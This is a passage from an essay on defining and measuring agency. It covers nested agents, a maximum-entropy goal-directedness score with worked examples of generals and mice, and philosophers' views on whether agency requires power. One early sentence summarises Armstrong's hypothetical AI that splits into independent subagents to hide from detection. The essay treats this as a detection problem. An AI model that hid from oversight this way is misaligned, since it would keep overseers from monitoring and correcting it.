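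Finding a causal border still depends on a frame, because someone must first choose the elements, their possible states and the rules by which they change. Kenton and colleagues need the same prior choice of variables. The border can also depend on the network's current state. Two elements that only copy each other have a border, so having a border has little to do with having a goal. Causal borders seem better suited to finding Biehl's entities than to deciding which of them are agents. Even for finding entities, they exclude an animat's sensors and motors, which would imply that a person's eyes are part of the environment, a result most people would find surprising.

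### Agents inside agents

A system can have several borders, one inside another. In *How causal analysis can reveal autonomy in models of biological systems*, Marshall, Kim and colleagues (2017) examined a model of nine proteins that regulate cell division in yeast, in which each protein is either present or absent. One protein only sends signals to the others, so they left it out and calculated Φ for every group of the remaining eight. All eight together had the highest value, 0.431. A group of three had 0.090 and a group of six had only 0.001, but each had a higher value than any group formed by adding or removing one protein.

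Holding any one of the three proteins in the group in its final state makes the network reach the normal end of the cycle from more starting points, which is not true of any other protein. So both the whole network and a part of it are causally distinct units. This isn't enough to call the three proteins an agent, but it makes it easier to see how one agent could contain another.

In *Detecting agents and subagents*, Armstrong considers an AI that tries to hide by splitting into many independent subagents, so that no single place is especially important. He suggests looking for importance that was concentrated and then spread out. This might reveal a split, but not whether the subagents still form one agent.

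Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, argues that we need a theory of hierarchical agency, which would cover agents composed of other agents, such as companies and countries. In a simulation by Jørgensen and colleagues, a country with median voting behaved much like a single agent, although its citizens had their own preferences.

One can compare description lengths to decide which levels of a system to treat as agents. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to list a firm's decisions, 600 to describe them using the goal of profit, and 450 to describe them using separate goals for the sales and production departments. The firm is then an agent to some degree, and treating the departments as agents improves the predictions further. If the description with separate goals took 620 bits, it would be better to treat the departments only as parts of the firm.

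One critic of Kulveit's proposal objects that this second situation is the usual one for minds. The critic thinks that a single human mind can be described as a collection of agents, but that this is a very poor model and isn't very useful. The critic also says the idea is far more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. The critic expects the first AIs with general intelligence to have components with different abilities and tendencies, few of them much like agents. The reply was that such an AI, like a human mind, can reasonably be modelled as a composite.

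Neither side offered a measurement, and ordinary examples don't settle the matter. Suppose someone sets an alarm in the evening for six the next morning, then switches it off when it rings. We can predict this quite well by treating her as two agents, an evening one who wants to get up and a morning one who wants to sleep. We can also treat her as one person who changes her mind when she is tired, and that description is probably shorter. The two-agent description would be worth its extra length if each agent made plans against the other, for example if the evening self put the alarm on the far side of the room and the morning self had already hidden the batteries.

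Sometimes no part of a system is an agent by itself because different parts supply the ingredients of agency. *Decomposing Agency* considers such systems and separates the ingredients into goals, planning, awareness of the situation, and the means to act. In a driverless taxi, for example, the passenger supplies the destination, a routing program plans the way, cameras and satellites locate the car, and the motor and wheels move it.

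The routing program has no destination of its own, since it plans a route to wherever the next passenger wants to go. The motor and wheels move according to the signals they receive, like the brainless body that a computer on Mars controls. But if we draw the boundary around all four parts, the short description "it is going to the airport" lets us predict a great deal, including that the taxi will take another route if the police close a road. When the passenger gets out, the combination stops being an agent with that goal, but the passenger remains one.

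The same routing program may be guiding a thousand other taxis at that moment, which makes it part of a thousand other agents, each with a different destination. Under integrated information theory, an element can contribute to only one conscious system at a time. The predictive definition of agency has no such rule, so it allows agents to overlap as well as contain one another.

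## Whether agency can be separated from power

The commenter who proposed the predictive definition in 2015 noticed that it picks out powerful agents in particular, so giving someone an army increases their agency. The commenter wasn't sure whether this was desirable.

A small calculation shows why the army has this effect. Suppose a general wants to take the enemy's capital. Without an army, his only choice each day is whether to ask the king for troops. With an army, he can give any of 16 orders each day. In both cases one option serves his aim best, and he always picks it. Listing his choices over 100 days takes 100 bits without the army and 400 bits with it. Someone who knows his aim can predict every choice and doesn't need the list. Ignoring the bits needed to state the aim, knowing it therefore saves four times as many bits when he has an army, even though he and his aim are the same.

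The increase is far larger if we draw the boundary around the soldiers too. If 10,000 soldiers can each march in one of four directions, listing one day's march takes 20,000 bits. The general's aim predicts the whole march, but mostly because the soldiers obey him. Even without knowing his aim, knowing that they all go where he sends them reduces the 20,000 bits to the 2 bits that specify the direction. If the question is about the general himself, the army should stay outside the boundary.

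The commenter gave no reasons for being unsure, but there are reasons on both sides. People often say that money, tools or staff give someone more agency, meaning that she can now do more of what she wants. But the general's aims, knowledge and judgement are the same the day after the army arrives as the day before, so a measure that shows his agency quadrupling overnight partly reflects the king's budget.

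The commenter suggested that anyone who wanted to leave such things out could define power separately, but didn't say how to then remove power from agency.

### Where power enters the mouse's score

MacDermott and colleagues measure how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than guessing does. Their measure, called maximum entropy goal-directedness, is exact enough to show where power matters.

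The assumption of a goal has to yield a probability for each choice. For every level of success that the system could have, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as possible. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name.) If *q* is one of these policies, *d* the system's choice, *s* what it observes and *n* the number of options, the score is

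max over *q* of the average of Σ [ log *q*(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*) ]

The sum is over all the system's decisions, and the average is over what the system actually does. For a single decision, *q* gives each option a probability proportional to exp(*β* × expected utility). Choice is random when *β* is 0, and the system picks better options more reliably as *β* increases.

For the mouse that heads for the cheese with probability 0.8, let the utility be +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best prediction then has *β* = log 2, which gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The average natural logarithm of the predicted probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so the mouse scores 0.19, which equals 0.28 bits. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69, or 1 bit. (The paper labels the first policy as if its expected utility were 0.8. It is actually 0.8 − 0.2 =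 0.6, but this doesn't affect the score.)

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because consistent failure is as unlikely to be an accident as consistent success. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make this score negative instead.

The measure already excludes one part of power, the size of the effects. If we multiply every utility by ten, the best *β* becomes ten times smaller and the predictions stay the same. A person who chooses which of four valleys to flood can therefore get the same score as one who chooses which of four lamps to light.

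Power still matters, because a system scores zero for any goal that its decisions can't affect. Every policy then does equally well, so the best prediction is pure guessing. A mouse in a maze without cheese, for example, scores zero for the goal of getting cheese.

The number of options also limits the score, which can be at most the sum of log *n* over all decisions, where *n* is the number of options at each decision. This maximum is 0.69 nats for one choice between two options and 2.77 for one choice among 16. For a game of 100 chess moves with 30 options each, it is about 340 nats, or 491 bits. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that the system is pursuing the goal rather than acting at random, and a larger problem gives the system more chances to provide such evidence.

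More power doesn't always mean a higher score, though. The score measures how much the outcome depends on the general's choices. If his army is so strong that it will take the capital whatever he orders, every policy does equally well, and his score for taking the capital is zero, just as it is when he has no army.

A small experiment shows a milder version of this. In a grid of 4 rows and 10 columns, a simulated agent has to get from the top left corner to the top right while avoiding a cliff along the top row. With probability 0.3, wind carries it one extra square up. MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal from one square to two, three and four, and measured the best policy each time. The scores were 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. They say the score decreases as the task gets easier, although the fourth score is higher than the third.

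When the algorithm searched for the goal that best predicted the agent, the scores stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted its path better than the official one. Similarly, a general who can't lose may still choose his orders to win quickly or lose few men, and he could score highly for that.

A second experiment replaced some of the agent's moves with random ones. With one random move in ten, the score for the true goal was only 2.4, and with five in ten it was 0.20. The score probably drops so steeply because the model treats serious mistakes as less likely than minor ones, while these agents stepped off the cliff as readily as they made any other mistake. If so, the measure would also greatly lower the score of someone whose hand slips at random, whatever she was trying to do.

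### Orders that never arrive

A paralysed person makes no choices, so she scores zero for every goal. MacDermott and colleagues advise against reading such a score as proof that a system has no goals, because they regard it as a measure of the evidence for goal-directedness that a particular set of variables provides.

The score depends heavily on which variables we consider. With a flexible enough set of utility functions, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score for its own actions, so we would learn very little from a language model's score for the text it writes. If we leave out the variable a system is optimizing, its score may be misleadingly low. Calculating the score also requires testing other policies in the system's environment, which may take too much computation in large problems.

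A system scores zero for any goal it can't affect, which is more troubling when the system does act. Suppose the general's messenger has deserted without his knowing. Every day the general studies the map and writes whichever of his 16 possible orders would best help take the capital. He scored 2.77 per order for that goal until the messenger left, but now he scores zero because his orders don't affect the capital. Yet he writes the same orders he would have written otherwise, and anyone who knows his goal can still predict the next one.

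The trouble comes from predicting his choices from their actual consequences, when he chooses by the consequences he expects. If we calculate the score in a model of the world as he believes it to be, where the orders arrive, it is 2.77 again. The "high-level effects" in the predictive definition would likewise have to include effects that the system only expects to have.

So a goal can predict someone's behaviour even when they have no power to achieve it. The arrangement is unstable, because the general will eventually wonder why he gets no reports, and he will stop writing orders once he learns the truth. This shows that people notice when they have no power, but it doesn't show that he had no aim while he was writing.

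If the orders arrive but a flooded river keeps the army from the capital, an observer doesn't need to know what the general believes. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect one thing only through another, it scores at least as high for the intermediate thing as for the final one. Before the flood, the general therefore scored at least as high for the army's position as for the fall of the capital. After the flood, the army's position can no longer affect whether the capital falls, but his orders still move the army in the same way, so his score for its position is unchanged.

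### Dividing by the number of options

The simplest way to remove the army's contribution is to divide a system's score by the highest score that any system with the same number of options could get. A general who always makes the best choice then scores 1 whether he has 2 options or 16.

The third row of the table describes a general who picks the best of 16 orders four times out of five and otherwise picks one of the others at random. All the wrong orders are equally bad.

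| System | Options | Score | Ceiling | Score ÷ ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller with one switch, always right | 2 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1 |
| General, always right | 16 | 2.77 | 2.77 | 1 |
| General, right 80% of the time | 16 | 1.73 | 2.77 | 0.62 |
| Paralysed person | 1 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

The ratio gives the controller the same score as a perfect general and a much higher score than a good one, because it measures how consistently something pursues a goal and ignores how much that thing has to get right. Many people would hesitate to say that a general's occasional mistakes give him less agency than a thermostat.

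The ratio also depends on trivial differences between options. Suppose the general can choose between two orders and write either in black or blue ink, which makes four options. He always gives the right order, and the colour makes no difference to his aim. His score is log 4 − log 2 = 0.69, the same as when ink colour isn't counted. But the ceiling doubles to 1.39, so his ratio drops from 1 to 0.5.

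We could avoid this by dividing by the highest score any policy could get for the same goal. The colour of the ink would then cancel out, and he would score 1 again.

This still doesn't help with the paralysed person, for whom both numbers are zero and the result is undefined. That is perhaps better than a result of zero, since it doesn't rank her below a thermostat, but it still doesn't distinguish her from a stone.

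### Giving everyone the same surroundings

We could give everyone the same army, or none, instead of correcting for the army. Chess players start with the same pieces, so the result depends on how they play. We could likewise give two generals the same map and the same number of wooden regiments, and compare how well the aim of winning predicts their moves. The size of the army each commands outside the game would not affect the comparison.

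The political theorist Peter Morriss distinguishes ability from ableness in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987), and the distinction explains what this comparison removes. An ability is what someone can do when conditions are suitable, while ableness is what she can do in her actual conditions. A pianist on a desert island with no piano has the ability to play a sonata but not the ableness.

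The war game removes the difference between a general with troops and one without, but it still measures ability, which is itself a kind of power. A system that could not bring about anything under any conditions would fail the test, however much it wanted to win. So the method separates agency from the power that circumstances provide, but not from the power a system keeps when its circumstances change.

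Agency and power are not always easy to tell apart. A general who has never had an army may play a war game badly for lack of practice. The choice of standard surroundings can also decide the result, as it did for a chess program averaged over many situations. A war game on a map, for example, favours people who read maps well.

A paralysed person can't move the wooden regiments by hand, but her score may be as good as anyone's if the standard surroundings include equipment she can control. Many people who can't move their limbs can move their eyes, and a camera that follows her gaze could let her choose a regiment and a square. If she can't move her eyes either, the equipment would have to read signals from her brain.

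There must be some limit to what the equipment may do, since a stone and a chess computer attached to it would together play chess very well. *Whimsical Desires* (Milligan, 2007) explains and defends a restriction that the philosopher Galen Strawson proposed for a related problem. The restriction is that we shouldn't say a thing is disposed to do something if it would first have to be turned into an agent. Otherwise a pile of chemicals would be disposed to applaud at the end of an opera, since it would applaud if someone organised it into a suitable person.

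For the war game, this means that the equipment may carry out a choice but not make it. We can check this by connecting the camera and motors to a stone instead of to her. If they still play well, they were making the choices, and if they play well only when connected to her, she was. The test doesn't require a theory of what an agent is, but it can't rule out equipment that does half of the thinking.

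### Ignoring effects and looking inside

A third way to separate agency from power is to ignore a system's effects and examine its internal organisation. If the paralysed person's brain represents the map, compares possible moves and settles on one, that might be enough for agency, whatever happens afterwards.

MacDermott and colleagues see some advantages in this. If we could work out the method a neural network uses, we might be able to tell which variables its goals involve, even in situations where we have never observed it. They hope to apply their own measure to goals that refer to a network's internal states. But they think reverse engineering neural networks is still at an early stage, and that studying behaviour is easier for now.

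A system's internal workings don't determine its goal. A thermostat that sends a signal when a room is cold keeps the room comfortable if it controls a heater, but makes the room colder and colder if it controls a cooler. If the thermostat has a goal at all, we can't identify it from the circuits without knowing what the signal is supposed to do.

A human brain is a much better candidate for agency without power, because it contains so many connected memories and expectations that few interpretations fit all of them. Even so, we would identify a pattern of brain activity as the intention to move a regiment north partly because such patterns used to lead to such movements, or would if the nerves were intact. The identification therefore still depends partly on past or possible effects, and a person who became paralysed last year has many of both.

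### Wanting something and trying to get it

In *Mental Reality* (1994), Strawson imagined creatures with neither agency nor power. His "weather watchers" are intelligent beings who live rooted to the ground and take a deep interest in the local weather. They have beliefs and sensations, and they hope for sunshine or rain, but their bodies are incapable of any behaviour and they have no disposition to behave.

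If such creatures are possible, then wanting something doesn't involve being disposed to act. This contradicts the theory of desire that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the most widely held. On that theory, Nora wants tea because she is disposed to get herself some, and her pleasant thoughts about tea are only side effects of the desire.

Milligan's defence of Strawson relies on ordinary people, so it does not depend on whether the weather watchers are really possible, which one could doubt. We want many things that we can do nothing about. We can wish that something in the past had gone differently, or that the sun will shine on a certain spot in the distant future. Milligan argues that such wishes can be serious desires, rather than merely idle, when we have them for someone else's sake.

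In his example, a man's best friend has written a paper claiming that a strange substance on a distant planet is water. The man hopes his friend is right, so once he understands the paper, he also wants the substance to be water. The subject may bore him, and he could do nothing about the planet, but the desire is serious because the friendship matters to him.

An opponent can reply that the man is disposed to act, because he would act if he believed it would help. Milligan thinks this stretches the idea of a disposition too far. If any change in belief were allowed, Gandhi would count as disposed to commit mass murder, since he would have done so if he had come to think it desirable and had the opportunity. Milligan therefore excludes changes in what a person thinks is desirable and in which actions she thinks would bring it about. Under this restriction, the man is at most disposed to acquire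 a disposition to act.

Milligan argues that this last distinction makes a moral difference, though he notes that some commentators on Strawson regard it as a quibble. In his view, we blame someone who is disposed to kill, but someone who is merely capable of becoming so disposed is at worst morally weak, and perhaps no weaker than everyone else.

A paralysed person differs from a weather watcher because she is still disposed to try to act. Milligan counts this as being disposed to act, and says that such a person remains an agent, though an incapacitated one. Her situation is frustrating partly because she has dispositions that don't lead to actions.

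We can now distinguish between having a goal, being disposed to pursue it and being able to succeed.

| Case | Has the goal | Disposed to pursue it | Can succeed by acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather watcher who wants rain | Yes | No | No |
| Paralysed person who wants to leave the room | Yes | Yes | No |
| General whose messenger has deserted | Yes | Yes, and acts | No |
| General with a working army | Yes | Yes, and acts | Yes |

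Strawson's and Milligan's arguments concern the first two columns. If they are right, something can have a goal without having any power or even a disposition. The arguments don't show that a weather watcher is an agent. If an agent is something that acts in pursuit of its goals, it would be odd to call a weather watcher one, because it wants things but has no way to act on what it wants.

Being disposed to pursue a goal doesn't require actual power either, as the paralysed person and the general without a messenger show. But it does seem to require some belief that one's actions could help. A person who has been paralysed for years may want to leave the room as much as ever but no longer believe that trying could make any difference. On Milligan's restriction, she may then have lost the disposition to try. A loss of power can thus lead to a loss of agency by changing what someone believes.

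The weather watchers may also be less powerless than they look. Strawson's argument is about public behaviour, which Milligan contrasts with the kind of action involved in mental arithmetic. A weather watcher that wonders whether it will rain tomorrow might recall last week's clouds and work out an answer. If we draw the agent's boundary around the part of its mind that directs its attention, the rest of its mind belongs to the environment, and the agent has considerable power over it. The same is true of the paralysed person. To remove all of her power, we would have to take away her control over her thoughts, and it is much less clear that an agent would then be left.

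### Whether an agent has to make a difference

The sociologist Giddens (1984), in *The Constitution of Society*, thinks that agency can't exist without power. In his view, acting means being able to intervene in the world, or to refrain from intervening, and so to influence what happens. Someone who loses all ability to make a difference is no longer an agent. He describes power as the means of getting things done, and says that human action directly implies it.

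Giddens's argument rests on the view that whether someone did something doesn't depend on what they intended. An officer on a submarine who means to change course, but pulls the wrong lever and sinks a battleship, has still sunk it. In another case, a malicious person balances a cup so that the next person to pick it up will spill the coffee. When this happens, the person who picked up the cup spilled the coffee, even though only the malicious person intended it. For Giddens, agency belongs to whoever did the thing and could have acted differently.

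Giddens's definition is almost the reverse of the predictive definition, which centers on goals. The person who presses a dam's buttons at random does a great deal in Giddens's sense, even though assuming they have a goal doesn't help us predict what they will press.

Giddens holds that agency requires only a little power. A shopkeeper who hands over the money at gunpoint may be said to have "no choice", but she still acts, because she could refuse, however terrible the consequences. Someone who blinks when something moves close to their eyes does not act in this sense. Giddens also holds that people in subordinate positions can nearly always influence those above them in some way. The general without an army can petition the king, so he is already an agent. Giddens's argument makes some power a condition of agency, but it gives no reason to think that an army makes anyone more of an agent.

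It also doesn't establish that the general captured the city. Giddens gives the example of a man who switches on a light and unknowingly alerts a burglar, who then spends a year in prison. Giddens says the man turned on the light and probably also alerted the burglar, but didn't send him to prison, because too much else had to happen first. What counts as the general's action therefore depends on how reliably his soldiers carry out his orders.

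Giddens's position is convincing as an account of doing. A completely paralysed person does nothing in the world, and she can't refrain from anything either, since refraining requires the ability to act. But his argument isn't about whether she has goals or would try to pursue them. Those who call her an agent may mean someone who has goals and is disposed to act on them, while Giddens may mean someone who can act.

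The Causal Incentives Working Group, whose members study agents with causal diagrams, treats power as one ingredient among several. In a post for the group, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues list eight dimensions of agency:

- how many options a system has;
- how much influence its behaviour has;
- how quickly it adapts to changes;
- how effectively it adapts;
- how wide a range of changes it can adapt to;
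- how many different goals it could take on;
- how coherently it pursues a goal over time;
- how strongly it tends to preserve itself.

Some researchers call adaptation the most important feature of goal-directed agents. Their example is Mr Jones, who would water his lawn less if someone replaced the grass with a type that needs less water.

Separate dimensions answer the worry about the army fairly well. The army increases the general's influence and the number of his options, but leaves the other dimensions much as they were. The working group's own example is a language model, which has more influence when millions of people use it than when only its developers do, though the model may be identical in both cases. Nobody has to decide whether it has become more of an agent overall. The group leaves open whether a smaller set of independent dimensions could replace the list.

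At zero, though, the dimensions are no longer independent. A system with no options can't adapt, because it has nothing to change. If its behaviour has no consequences, it has none to respond to. The group accepts this and says in a footnote that it doesn't call a completely paralysed person an "agent", although others might. Likewise, if Mr Jones's sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, but he may have plenty in one that includes his walking around the garden.

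The group says it includes influence because an agent's behaviour must have consequences "in order to be relevant". That is a reason to study influential agents, especially for people who worry about what AI systems might do, and Armstrong had much the same reason in 2015. But it doesn't support the claim that an agent without influence is impossible.

Power in the reply's sense can exist without agency, since an asteroid can have large effects. Busch-Jensen (2026), in *Reframing Power*, would call this force, which an earthquake or the current in a cable also has. For him, power consists in what a person can choose to do. He adopts most of the philosopher Guido Parietti's definition of power, which requires "having possibilities for effective action, and representing these possibilities as such", and adds that the possibilities must matter to the person.

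On this definition, only agents have power, and an agent has the power to do something only if it knows it can. Suppose reinforcements have reached the general's camp but nobody has told him. He could order a successful attack, but he lacks that power because he doesn't know it's possible. The general whose messenger has deserted also lacks the power, because he wrongly believes he can order an attack. Power in this sense requires both that an action is possible and that the general believes it is, whereas only his belief matters for predicting which orders he writes.

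Busch-Jensen sometimes overstates the contrast between power and force. He says that a mother who forces her protesting child into a car seat acts with force rather than power, as a falling piano does. That may describe how the child experiences it, but unlike a piano, the mother chose to do it, could have waited, and would have done it differently if the buckle had been on the other side.

### Getting one's way through other people

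The economist Amartya Sen uses the word "agency" for a person's pursuit of whatever she values, whether or not it benefits her. In his Dewey Lectures, *Well-being, Agency and Freedom* (1985), he distinguishes control from effective power, which accounts of freedom often combine. Someone has control if she directs the process herself. She has effective power if what she would choose happens, whoever directs the process. In *Inequality Reexamined* (1992), he applies this distinction to malaria. People who would choose to live without malaria get what they would choose if the government eradicates it, although none of them individually controls the campaign.

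He also distinguishes between the success of the things a person values and her success in bringing them about herself. Someone who wants her country to become independent has the first kind of success when it does, even if she was ill in bed throughout the struggle. She has the second kind only if she played some part in achieving independence.

A paralysed person can have effective power, in Sen's sense, without control. Suppose her carers know her well and arrange the house, her visitors and her money as she would wish. Her goals then predict what happens in the house very accurately. On MacDermott and colleagues' measure, the carers' decisions score highly for her goals, because the carers make the choices that affect the outcome. Her own score is still zero. The measure therefore attributes the pursuit of her goals to the carers, although she has the effective power because the goals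 are hers.

How much of this is hers depends on what would happen if she changed her mind. If she can signal by moving her eyes, the carers can follow her new wishes, so she has some control. The general depends on other people in the same way, since he takes the city only if soldiers do as he asks. If she can't signal, the carers can only keep doing what she used to want. An observer could then predict what the household does just as well from her goals of last year, and couldn't tell if her goals had changed.
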